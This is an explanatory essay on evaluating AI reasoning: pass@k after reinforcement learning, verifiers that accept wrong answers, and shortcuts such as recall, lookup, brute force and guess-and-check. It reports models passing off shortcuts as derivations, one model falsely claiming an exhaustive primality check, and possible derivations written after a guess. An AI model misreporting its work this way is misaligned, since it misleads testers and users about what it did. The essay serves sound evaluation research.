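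With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base model, at some point between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss. For each of the smaller models, the loss came from 33 problems (about 3%) that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. On one problem, whose correct answer is 179/250, a trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. It had produced the step needed for the right answer but then rejected it.

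*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism. Training draws a small group of attempts at each problem, and a group with no correct attempt contains nothing to reinforce. If a model is right 1% of the time and each group has eight attempts, 92% of groups contain no correct attempt. The model can then settle on a wrong answer before training rewards the right one.

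Yang also trained five models from a single base model and measured their pass@k directly up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 further problems. The four trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the fifth, trained to imitate written solutions, solved 24 more.

These differences are small enough for lucky answers to matter. The grader checked only final answers, and in an earlier test the base model averaged 18 different answers per problem, compared with about four after reinforcement learning. More variety gives more chances to hit the right value by accident. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, since Yang obtained complete correct solutions from a base model for nine problems that a trained model kept failing. Even when that trained model received the first 4,096 tokens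 of a correct solution, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

So reinforcement learning seems to leave some models unable to solve a few problems they could once solve, but crossing pass@k curves are weak evidence that it taught them nothing. The effect of model size is also unclear. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that reinforcement learning built real reasoning ability in the smaller ones but mainly made the larger ones more efficient. Yang's results might have suggested the opposite. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the strongest current systems.

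### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers brings the guessing problem back. If it accepts one wrong submission in 1,000, a solver with no correct answers has a 64% chance of getting one accepted in 1,024 tries. The same applies to a model that judges reasoning. If 100 attempts reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the judge has an independent 2% chance of accepting each one, the chance that at least one passes is 87%.

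Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when a model keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer. They used the original unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the checker, then ran the accepted programs through much more thorough tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. More attempts can't fix this, because resampling only increases the chance that some program passes. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts would leave them less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt.

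The share of accepted answers that are wrong also rose with the number of attempts. The model solves the easy tasks early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, on which a wrong program is more likely to pass. In an invented example, half the tasks are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt of a correct, accepted answer | 80% | 1% |
| Chance per attempt of a wrong, accepted answer | 1% | 2% |
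| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 67% |

With one attempt per task, about 4% of accepted answers are wrong. If the model retries each task until an answer is accepted, 34% are wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four. One attempt then earns an average of 0.35 points per task, while unlimited attempts lose an average of 0.70.

Stroebl and colleagues found that, with the same penalty for wrong answers, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. Their models are old, and the exact numbers depend on the tests, but the accuracy ceiling applies to any checker that accepts some wrong answers.

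Checkers can also be inconsistent. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program, so a program that failed could pass when resubmitted unchanged. Rejecting correct programs is also common. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one program that the benchmark listed as correct. These rejections waste attempts and lower scores, but they don't let wrong answers through.

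### What to report with a pass@k score

A pass@k score means little without both k and n, the number of attempts actually made. The limits on each attempt also matter. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a base model on comparison questions. With 64 attempts, the model solved 6% without a search tool or other outside help, and 84% when each attempt could use a tool once.

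With a fixed budget, a tester usually learns more from adding questions than from making extra attempts at the same ones. In Yang's simulations of one comparison, spreading about a million attempts over 4,000 problems gave an 88% chance of detecting a real difference, compared with 49% when they were spread over 1,000.

Along with the guess rate, the tester should report the pass@k that guessing alone would achieve. If that pass@k is close to the model's score, the tester needs a smaller k or an answer format that is harder to guess.

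The tester should also report how the final answer is selected. If a verifier selects it, the tester should report how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. If a vote or a judge selects it, the tester should report the accuracy of the selected answers alongside pass@k. If only the reference answer can identify the correct attempt, the tester should state that pass@k is an upper limit on the accuracy a user could get.

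Evaluations should also report consistency. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), which came before Jiang and colleagues' paper with the same short title, proposes Cover@τ, the share of questions on which at least a proportion τ of the attempts are correct. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, a model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts before any reinforcement learning. Its Cover@τ fell quickly once even 20% of attempts had to be correct.

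They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ at each τ. At k = 1,024, more than 99% of the weight falls on success rates below 0.5%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model is ever right. These are their averages over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems:

| Training method | Pass@1 | Right in at least 20% of attempts | Right in at least 80% of attempts |
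|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Models trained with GRPO and GSPO, two reinforcement learning methods, have almost the same pass@1. Over repeated attempts, the GRPO model solves more of the questions at least once, but fewer of them reliably.

The threshold τ should be well above the guess rate, so 20% is too low for four-option questions, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. For an unsolved problem with a sound verifier, consistency hardly matters, because one object that the verifier accepts settles the question. Consistency also can't rule out a shortcut that works every time, such as extending the pattern in the Olympiad tiling problem.

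## What a correct and checked answer does not show

Passing every check proves that an answer is right, but doesn't show how the solver reached it. A solver who says that 8051 is 83 × 97 may have tried one prime after another, remembered the factors, or noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The verifier does the same multiplication in each case.

A tester who wants to predict how the solver will do on other numbers needs to know which method it used, even though someone who only needs the factors doesn't. Trying primes becomes impractical as the factors grow, the difference of squares is quick to find only when the two factors are close together, and a remembered answer doesn't help with any other number. The likelihood ratio groups these routes as ways of being right without the intended work, but each leaves different traces and needs a different remedy.

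### Memory

One physics problem asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length, which would shrink to a point if nothing stretched it. The tension in each piece is proportional to how far the piece has stretched. As a result, horizontal distance grows at a constant rate with the mass passed along the rope, and height is a quadratic function of that mass. The rope therefore forms a parabola, whereas an ordinary hanging chain forms a curve called a catenary.

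*Right Answer, Wrong Method*, by Ren, Zhai and colleagues, describes how a language model got full credit on this problem. The model got stuck on the tension, wrote that it recalled the parabola as a "known fact", and added a two-line justification.

A tester can detect recall by changing a condition so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. If the rope has a natural length above zero, its shape is no longer a parabola, so a solver who recites the old answer fails. The tester then has to work out the new answer, which a witness question makes unnecessary. For example, the tester can make a new factoring problem by multiplying two new primes, then check the answer with the same verifier.

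Using fresh instances rules out remembered answers but not remembered methods. A solver who has read that (*i* − *j*)² solves the matrix problem can use it at every size. Most testers would be happy with that, since applying a known method is a real ability, but they can't conclude that the solver discovered the method.

### Lookup

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. On his site, "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

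Checking the proofs could not have exposed this mistake, because the mistake was about where they came from. GPT-5 had still done something useful, since a paper that the keeper of the list has missed is hard to find. This was evidence of skill at searching the literature, but many readers took it as evidence of mathematical discovery.

The same confusion can affect an ordinary test. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, covers Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model in parallel. It was available only through a website, where it searched so readily that it often found write-ups of the problems it was supposed to solve alone. It even searched the web for a grade-school word problem about flagstones. xAI suggested running the ordinary Grok 4 several times without search and looking at the best solution, which gives a rough idea of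 what Grok 4 Heavy can do.

A tester can find out how much lookup contributes by running published and newly written questions of similar difficulty, with search on and off. If search helps much more on the published questions, the model is probably looking up their answers. With search off, the model can still recall answers it has memorized, and blocking known sites doesn't block copies of the answers elsewhere. If search has to stay on, the tester should log every page the model opens. For a supposedly unsolved problem, an expert should also search for earlier solutions before anyone announces a new one.

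### Brute force

One problem adapted from the 2025 AIME is to count the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. The answer, 885,735, is nearly impossible to guess. A person would have to sort the numbers by their remainders and work through the cases, but a short program can test all 387 million triples. Epoch AI reports that the problem is easy with a Python script, but that Grok 4 without one got it right in only 2 of 100 attempts.

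Comparing a model's scores with and without code is a good test for brute force. Because code can make brute force practical, the tester also has to say which setting a score comes from. xAI, for example, reported AIME scores with a Python tool, although the competition's problems aren't meant to stay hard for someone who can write programs.

A larger problem can remove the advantage. Since 729 is 3⁶ and 2,187 is 3⁷, the tester could use 3⁶⁰ and 3⁶¹ instead. No program could list the triples, but a solver who understands the remainders only has to repeat the same argument more times. (A solver could still count the triples for small exponents and extend the pattern.)

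### The factors of RSA-260

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could confirm this with one division, but for six days nobody outside the project knew how Lu had found the number. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had seemingly not used AI, and presumed that Lu had divided by randomly chosen primes until one worked. Both guesses were wrong. Readers could have ruled out the random primes, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits, but they could not have told from the factor whether Lu had used AI.

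Lu's technical account, which Root.cz summarises, describes a known algorithm, the general number field sieve. It looks for two squares that differ by a multiple of the number, as 90² and 7² do for 8051. Nobody can find such squares directly for a 260-digit number, so the program collects relations between numbers that split into small primes, a step called sieving. It then solves a huge system of equations to find a combination of relations in which every prime appears an even number of times, which makes both sides squares.

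Sieving took 3,813 of the roughly 4,900 GPU-days and produced 8.3 billion different relations. Solving the equations, which formed a table with 656 million rows, took another 467 GPU-days. Most of the rest was spent choosing the polynomials that define the relations.

Several things contributed to the result:

| Contribution | What Lu used |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | The general number field sieve, with no new mathematical attack |
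| Software | CADO-NFS, an existing free program, heavily optimised and partly moved to GPUs |
| Hardware | About 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000 |
| AI agents | Cognition's Devin, which helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs |

In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250 with the same program, using 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Emmanuel Thomé, a member of that team, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation, or 8,100 core-years. Lu used a little over 13 GPU-years, so by that estimate each GPU did the work of about 600 of the older cores.

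That ratio reflects both faster chips and better code, as does Lu's own estimate that the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold from the best publicly known level. Checking the factors can't show how much each contributed, or how much the agents did. Separating the effects of chips and code would require running the old and new software on comparable hardware. Measuring the agents' share would require a different experiment, in which similar engineers do the same optimisation with and without agents.

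Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number, with help from Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that agents had again adapted existing open-source software to GPUs. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that the work used up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips. Two records so close together are good evidence that coding agents can help with this kind of engineering, but they don't show that a model has found a better way to factor.

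The factors of a much larger number would reveal more about how they were found. Cook says in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a 2048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. Known methods on ordinary computers couldn't have produced the factors of a fresh number of that size, so publishing them would be evidence of a new method, a quantum computer or a leak of the primes. In November 2026 people spread rumours that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048, but no lab claimed it and nobody produced the factors, which could have settled the matter.

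### The caveats Epoch AI wrote in advance

When Epoch AI announced its open problems, it listed reasons why a correct solution might show less about AI than it seemed to, so that raising them later wouldn't look like changing the standard after AI had met it.

*Collaboration.* In a typical case, an AI system works out examples and a person turns them into a general solution. Epoch AI planned to look at how the work was divided and give a result more weight if the AI system supplied more of the concepts. This standard is sensible, but it depends on the participants' records and memories. Even the participants may be unable to divide the credit, as with the M₂₃ solution.

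*Prior art.* A published result may already contain most of the solution, even if the people who tried the problem didn't know about it. Epoch AI considers this unlikely for well-known problems, and it wouldn't discount a solution that adapts known results in a new way, since much of mathematics works like that. GPT-5.4 Pro's improved Ramsey bound relied on a theorem from 2024, but the functions it submitted were new, so the bound seems to qualify as such an adaptation.

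A correct answer does not show how much conventional computing went into it. An AI system might suggest an efficient search, and a company might then run it for a month on a supercomputer. Epoch AI chose problems that brute force alone seemed unlikely to solve, but nobody had tried industrial-scale computing on most of them. The RSA factoring records aren't part of its collection, but they show that a known algorithm can factor larger numbers when somebody improves the code and pays for the machines.

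A misspecified verifier may accept an object that lacks the broader insight the mathematician wanted. The cause may be a simple bug, or the insight may be harder to test for than the mathematician thought. Epoch AI promised to report such cases and fix the verifier where possible.

A misspecified verifier is the easiest of these to investigate afterwards, because anyone can examine the object it accepted. Checking for prior art requires someone who knows the literature. It can be impossible to reconstruct who collaborated or how much computing was used unless the solver kept a log.

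### Guess-and-check

A solver that guesses and checks tests a few plausible candidates instead of every possibility. Ren and colleagues group guessing and checking with recall and search as "solution hacking". They count a solution as hacked if its final answer is correct but an essential step replaces the reasoning the question targets with a shortcut that experts wouldn't accept for that task.

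To judge a shortcut, a reviewer can ask whether it replaces a central step, whether it avoids the ability being tested instead of exercising it in another way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer independently. One chemistry solution fails all three criteria. Asked to identify a thallium salt, a model recalled thallium sulfate and checked that it is 81% metal by mass, as the question required. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). The solver was supposed to deduce the salt from the data, but the model used the data only to confirm a guess.

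To measure how often this happens, they had 21 PhD-level experts in mathematics, physics and chemistry label 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The experts judged 35% to be hacked. The sample deliberately included many solutions that an earlier automatic judge had flagged, so 35% isn't the usual rate on such problems.

The final judge was a majority vote of three language models. No model could vote on its own solution, and when one was excluded, the other two had to agree. The panel's verdicts matched the experts' 75% of the time. That is only moderately good, since a judge that called every solution clean would have matched them 65% of the time. The panel missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones.

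With this judge, shortcuts became much more common as the problems got harder:

| Problems | Solutions judged hacked |
|---|---|
| Easy textbook problems | 2.2% |
| Olympiad-level problems | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions | 37.4% |

These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, even though the definition requires a correct one. They also pool weaker models with stronger ones. Using only the strongest version from each model family lowers the last two rates to 16.1% and 26.3%.

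For a tester, the share of credited answers matters more. It ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models on the two harder groups, including these:

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers judged hacked | Correct and not hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
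| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers but drops to third when the hacked ones are removed. Weaker models took shortcuts more often, but shortcuts by stronger models were more likely to lead to a correct answer. About 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's hacked solutions ended in a correct answer, compared with 7% of GPT-4.1's.

Ren and colleagues call all these rates lower bounds because the judge missed more hacked solutions than it wrongly flagged. But it would be risky to treat Gemini's 8.2% as a minimum. With the error rates above, the judge would undercount only if more than about 30% of solutions were really hacked, and would otherwise overcount. Undercounting is still plausible overall. The labelled sample was unusual, and the judge flagged very few easy solutions, so its false alarms are probably rarer outside that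 sample. A separate correction for the sampling, applied to an earlier judge, also raised the estimated rate in mathematics from 31% to about 37%.

The form of the answer seems to matter too. Across benchmarks, the rate ranged from 16% on PHYBench, a very hard physics test, to 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and objects to be identified are easier to search for than formulas, but don't claim to have shown that this causes the difference. Numerical search, enumeration and extending patterns made up 25% of the hacked solutions in mathematics, but only 4% in physics and 6% in chemistry. Two thirds of the hacked solutions in physics involved a guessed or remembered formula. Asking for a formula may therefore discourage search but do little to prevent recall.

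### Is search a legitimate method?

An easily checked answer can make search more attractive, because the solver knows at once when it has succeeded. One of Ren and colleagues' examples asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162.3, and looked for primes between 200,130 and 200,200. That range contains only seven primes, so there are two possible runs of six. The right one is 200,131, 200,153, 200,159, 200,171, 200,177 and 200,183.

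Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because the solver ran a local numerical search instead of doing the number-theoretic derivation that the question was meant to test. A sceptic could reply that search is an ordinary mathematical method and that the solver used it well.

The same technique can be legitimate in one problem and a shortcut in another. Testing possible roots is fine if this is an accepted method and the solver covers every candidate. A numerical calculation is fine as a check on a result the solver has already derived. A solver may also cite a standard theorem, as long as deriving that theorem isn't the point of the question. The solver goes wrong by stopping at the first candidate that fits when others might fit too, or by inferring a general rule from a few cases.

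This distinction works well for the thallium salt, but it makes the six primes a poor example of hacking. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so once the product matches, no other answer is possible. The search therefore both finds the answer and proves it. It also makes sensible use of the fact that the primes are consecutive, though a solver who ignored that fact could still find all six by dividing by about 18,000 primes in turn. If the question was meant to test some other argument, the designer chose an answer that can be found without it.

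In the main study, models were told to solve each problem step by step and show their reasoning, but not that search wouldn't count. "Hacking" is a harsh word for using a method that the question allowed, and a tester who wants a derivation should ask for one in the prompt.

### Telling the model not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tried doing that. They gave three models the same hard problems with no special instruction and with each of four others, all of which let the model decline if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The results cover 1,008 answers per instruction:

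| Instruction | Correct and not hacked | Correct but hacked | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Avoid a list of forbidden shortcuts | 34.8% | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is the only one possible | 34.1% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| Follow a stated grading rule that allows justified search | 35.1% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Commit to a method first, then label any guessed steps | 31.3% | 2.0% | 22.5% |

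The strictest instruction lowered total accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts. That is right, but about two fifths of the loss came from solutions the judge had considered sound. The list of forbidden shortcuts looks like a better choice, since it halved the credited shortcuts at no overall cost to sound solutions. (For mathematics alone, the paper's introduction gives a fall in accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, while its appendix gives 52.8% to 44.0%.)

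Models also declined to answer many problems they would otherwise have got wrong. With the strictest instruction, wrong answers fell from 58.5% to 44.2%. On the mathematics competition problems, which were easier for the models, asking models to prove that the answer was the only one raised the share of sound solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%. Some models could evidently derive answers they had previously guessed.

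The judge saw only the written solution, so part of the improvement might come from models that still guessed the answer and then wrote something that looks like a derivation. Ren and colleagues included the option to decline, partly to reduce the incentive to do this.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances | Remembered or published answers | Remembered methods and any search that is still practical |
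| Sizes beyond search | Brute force | A better algorithm, or a clue about where to search |
| Logged computing and tool use | Lookup, search programs and outside help | Recall and guesses that use no tools |
| Transcript review | Shortcuts that the solver writes down | Shortcuts that it leaves out |
| A requested derivation | Answers that the solver can't justify | A remembered derivation, or one written after a guess |

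When a program can generate and check new instances of a problem, testing on them is usually the easiest way to start. The new instances have to be about as hard as the original, or the tester may mistake a failure caused by added difficulty for evidence that the original answer was recalled.

To put an answer beyond the reach of search, a designer has to choose a problem size that defeats the best search method, not just the obvious one. Factoring a 40-digit product of two 20-digit primes by trying primes could take more than 10¹⁸ divisions, but a good sieve program does it in about a second. Even if each prime in the six-prime question had 100 digits, a computer could quickly find them by testing the few thousand numbers around the sixth root of their product. Designers can look for such weaknesses by having an agent write search programs, as Balunović and colleagues did for MathConstruct.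 Designers should repeat this check as software improves, since Lu's work greatly reduced the computation the sieve needs.

A useful log records the tools available, the code the model ran, the pages it opened, the processor time and any human messages. It should also include failed runs, because succeeding on the first attempt is a different achievement from succeeding on the thousandth. To support claims about what an agent contributed, the log needs a comparison run without the agent. A model can recall an answer without calling any tool, so an empty log doesn't rule out recall.

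Transcripts can fill some of that gap, but reviewers have to check the work the solver says it did. In one of Ren and colleagues' cases, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, when it was actually 23² × 1,867. The automatic judge accepted the claim, and an expert found the error by doing the arithmetic. Looking for incorrect steps isn't enough either, because a numerical search can be free of errors and still avoid the intended work. When Ren and colleagues used a step-by-step error checker to look for hacked solutions, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were hacked, and it flagged 53% of the honest ones.

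Asking for a derivation can expose a lucky answer even when the reviewer doesn't know how the solver found it. In one 2024 Olympiad problem, a snail must cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. All but two rows hide one monster, and no column has more than one. The snail returns to the start whenever it meets a monster, and the fewest attempts that guarantee a crossing is 3. Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on the problem ten times, and in several runs the model gave the correct answer with a strategy that doesn't work. It proposed finding the monsters in two neighbouring columns and then zigzagging between the columns, which fails if the monsters are diagonally next to each other.

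A valid derivation proves the answer even if the solver guessed the answer first. It also shows that the solver can produce one, which may be all the tester wants to know. To test whether the solver can find a derivation without having seen one, the tester also needs a problem that is new to the solver.

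## Choosing a format outside mathematics, and when no certificate exists

A tester who asks for a derivation needs somebody to read it, and people who can judge hard reasoning are scarce. So it is worth looking for a cheaper check first, even in fields where nobody writes proofs. A designer can go through these questions in order:

1. What claim should the score support? Finding security flaws and judging whether a program is safe are different abilities, and they need different tests.
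2. Does a short witness exist? If a single object would settle the question, ask for the object.
3. Can somebody write a verifier, and can the tester trust it?
4. How common are valid witnesses? If random attempts often pass, the designer needs a larger or stricter version.
5. Could search or lookup produce a witness? This matters if the score is supposed to show reasoning, but not if it only has to show that the solver gets results.
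6. If no witness exists, which exact value depends on the whole derivation?
7. If there is no such value either, who will read the reasoning?

In mathematics, the designer can often stop at a construction problem or a formal proof. Elsewhere it usually takes longer to find a format:

| Task | Weak question | Stronger request | What checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Is there a bug? | An input that triggers it | Running the program |
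| Web research | Does a TV series with this cast exist? | The name of the series | A reference answer, backed by web pages |
| Empirical science | Does this stretch of DNA control that gene? | A prediction for an experiment the solver hasn't seen | The measurement |
| Legal or policy judgement | Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre? | A reasoned opinion | Expert readers |

### Software

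Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. If the question is whether the program has a bug, "yes" is a good guess, as it is for most software. If the question asks for an input that triggers the bug, the solver can answer 2100. The program gives that year 366 days, but it should have 365, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes failing test cases like this among the errors that somebody can confirm without understanding the whole solution.

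The verifier has to know what the program should have done. This is easy in the calendar example, and easier still when a program crashes. But many programs have no written specification, and behavior that looks like a bug may be intended.

The calendar program is wrong for three years in every 400, so a random year triggers the bug 0.75% of the time. A script that tries 1,000 random years will almost certainly hit one of them. This is fine if the score is meant to measure finding bugs by any means, but if it is meant to measure understanding code, the designer should choose a bug that random inputs almost never trigger.

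Passing tests is weaker evidence, because "there is no bug" is a claim about every input. The faulty calendar program would pass 100 random tests 47% of the time. Hand-picked tests can be better or worse than random ones. Someone who knows the century rule will test 2100, but a programmer who forgot it when writing the program will probably forget it when writing the tests. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the properties in its statement.

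### Web research

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions for AI agents that search the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people wrote them. The writer started with a person, place or thing, chose properties that together identify it, and asked for the object that has them all. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s TV series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father worked in law enforcement for more than 30 years.

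Anyone who knows the series can confirm these facts with a few searches, but a solver who has only the facts might have to look through hundreds of casts. The writer starts with the series, which is easier, just as someone can set a factoring problem by multiplying two primes. The writers also checked that another person couldn't answer within ten minutes and that the models of the time failed.

A number has only one prime factorisation, but more than one series might fit the clues, and a solver who found a series other than the reference answer would get no credit. BrowseComp therefore uses an exact-value format, even though its answers are as easy to confirm as witnesses are.

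Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took several precautions against this for the 300 handwritten questions about Korea in *K-BrowseComp*. Each question must have a single answer that won't change over time and involve at least four steps or conditions. One asks for the title of the thirteenth poem in a poet's tenth collection, and the solver first has to identify the poet from question 29 of a 2018 mock exam. When a model gave a definite answer that differed from the reference answer, the researchers checked whether it also fitted the question.

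GPT-5.5 got 45.67% of these questions right, compared with a reported 84.4% on BrowseComp. Korean sources may be harder for it to use, but K-BrowseComp also allowed only ten searches per question, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to language.

Lee and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 work backwards from web pages to write questions. Each question had to pass three filters. The answer must not appear in the results of a few direct searches, a model that has the page must be able to find the answer, and two models that can only search must fail to find it. Of 268 questions, 100 passed, and most of the others were rejected because a direct search turned up the answer.

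Lookup is a shortcut on most tests, but here it is the intended work, and the shortcut is answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions within four attempts without any tools. When agents could search, they often guessed from memory and used the web to check. More than half of their queries used information that had first appeared in their own reasoning, not in anything they had retrieved.

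In another experiment, the agents had a search tool, but the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The average success rate was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a sign that agents use search mainly for confirmation. But some of the remaining documents looked relevant and weren't, so the drop may partly show how easily agents are misled.

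*LiveBrowseComp* addresses this by asking about obscure facts from the previous 90 days. On its 335 questions, every model scored below 2% without tools, and scores with search were 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about as much effort on both, so the questions probably weren't harder. Because the facts soon stop being new, *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) has AI agents write replacement questions, and models without web tools score under 11% on them.

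Old questions also become easier because, as *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns, their answers leak into papers and logs. (The effect can be small: Anthropic lowered a BrowseComp score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 86.81% to 86.57% after removing newly found leaks.)

### Empirical science

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that scientists usually don't get the error messages that often alert programmers to mistakes, because an intermediate result is evidence about a hypothesis and doesn't confirm that the analysis is right. Suppose biologists disable a stretch of DNA using several methods, and the average activity of a nearby gene falls. One method might account for the whole fall, so the solver should go back to the individual measurements, and should also check whether the stretch physically touches the gene. Even after both checks, the data don't certify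 that the stretch controls the gene.

When no certificate exists, the tester can instead ask the solver to predict measurements from experiments whose results are secret or that nobody has run yet. The results have to be hard to guess. If the gene's activity falls in 80% of such experiments, a solver who says "fall" for ten of them gets all ten right about 11% of the time. The size of each change is harder to guess, as long as the tolerance is no wider than the measurement error requires.

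An accurate prediction doesn't prove the explanation behind it. A solver might have noticed that two genes usually change together without knowing why. Its score is then evidence only that it can predict. To test a claim about causes, a tester needs experiments in which the rival explanations predict different results.

When new measurements are too expensive, the designer can look for an exact value in existing data. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the solver is meant to predict the crystal structure of a compound of caesium, lead and bromine by calculating two ratios from the sizes of its ions and applying a set of rules. The answer is "distorted perovskite", which a chemist might already know and anyone else could guess from a short list of classes. Asking for the two ratios as well would make a lucky guess much less likely.

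AutoSciBench looks for such weaknesses automatically. Agents attempt each task several times, and a model searches the records for shortcuts, such as taking the answer from the output of a single tool. The system then changes the data or the question so that the answer depends on more of the analysis. Average accuracy on the resulting tasks was 22.4 percentage points lower than on human-written ones in computational biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science. The lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the tasks require better reasoning, since the system keeps revising them until they are hard, but the new tasks also got higher quality ratings.

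### Legal and policy judgements

Whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre depends on uncertain forecasts and on how much weight to give the people who would lose out, so no object or measurement can settle it. A "yes" is easy to guess, and experts may disagree about whether it is correct.

A designer could instead ask how much traffic will fall, or how a court will rule if somebody challenges the charge. These questions have checkable answers, but they test forecasting. If most challenges fail, a solver can predict most rulings without reading the cases. A court may also rule for reasons a good lawyer would think mistaken.

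Parts of a legal or policy opinion can still be checked. The opinion may cite a case that doesn't exist, add up the costs wrongly or contradict itself, and a critic can prove any of these errors by pointing to the relevant lines. So the tester can sometimes ask for a certificate that the opinion is wrong, even if nobody can certify that it is right.

### Witnesses for criticisms

Marro and colleagues built a test on this idea for a future in which models' answers are too difficult for people to grade. A critic must produce a witness for the criticism, such as a counterexample to one step of a proof. The judge only has to decide whether that criticism holds.

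In the first stage of the test, a model writes a question and answers it, and all the other models look for faults in both. If any criticism holds, the question is dropped. In the second stage, the other models answer the surviving questions. The model that wrote the question either accepts each answer or criticises it with a witness. A critic can also object that an answer leaves out too much to be checked. After a debate of up to five turns per side, the models not involved in the dispute vote on the criticism, and people decide only if the vote isn't unanimous.

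Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. With seven other models to answer each question, there were 2,464 possible answers, of which 1,897 were to questions that passed the first stage. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 of these and criticised 618, and the rest were failures to answer. The voting models upheld 566 of the criticisms, and only 44 went to people.

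The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 with rankings from three mathematics competitions. This is weak evidence, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and almost any sensible test would put those in roughly the right order. Replacing people with GPT-3.5 as the final judge barely changed the ranking, but that is also weak evidence, because people had decided so few of the disputes.

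An answer survives if no critic finds a provable mistake in it. If critics catch nine wrong answers in ten, one in ten survives, so survival has a likelihood ratio of at most 10 in favor of the answer being correct.

Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), which would mean that at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. There could be more missed errors, because two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

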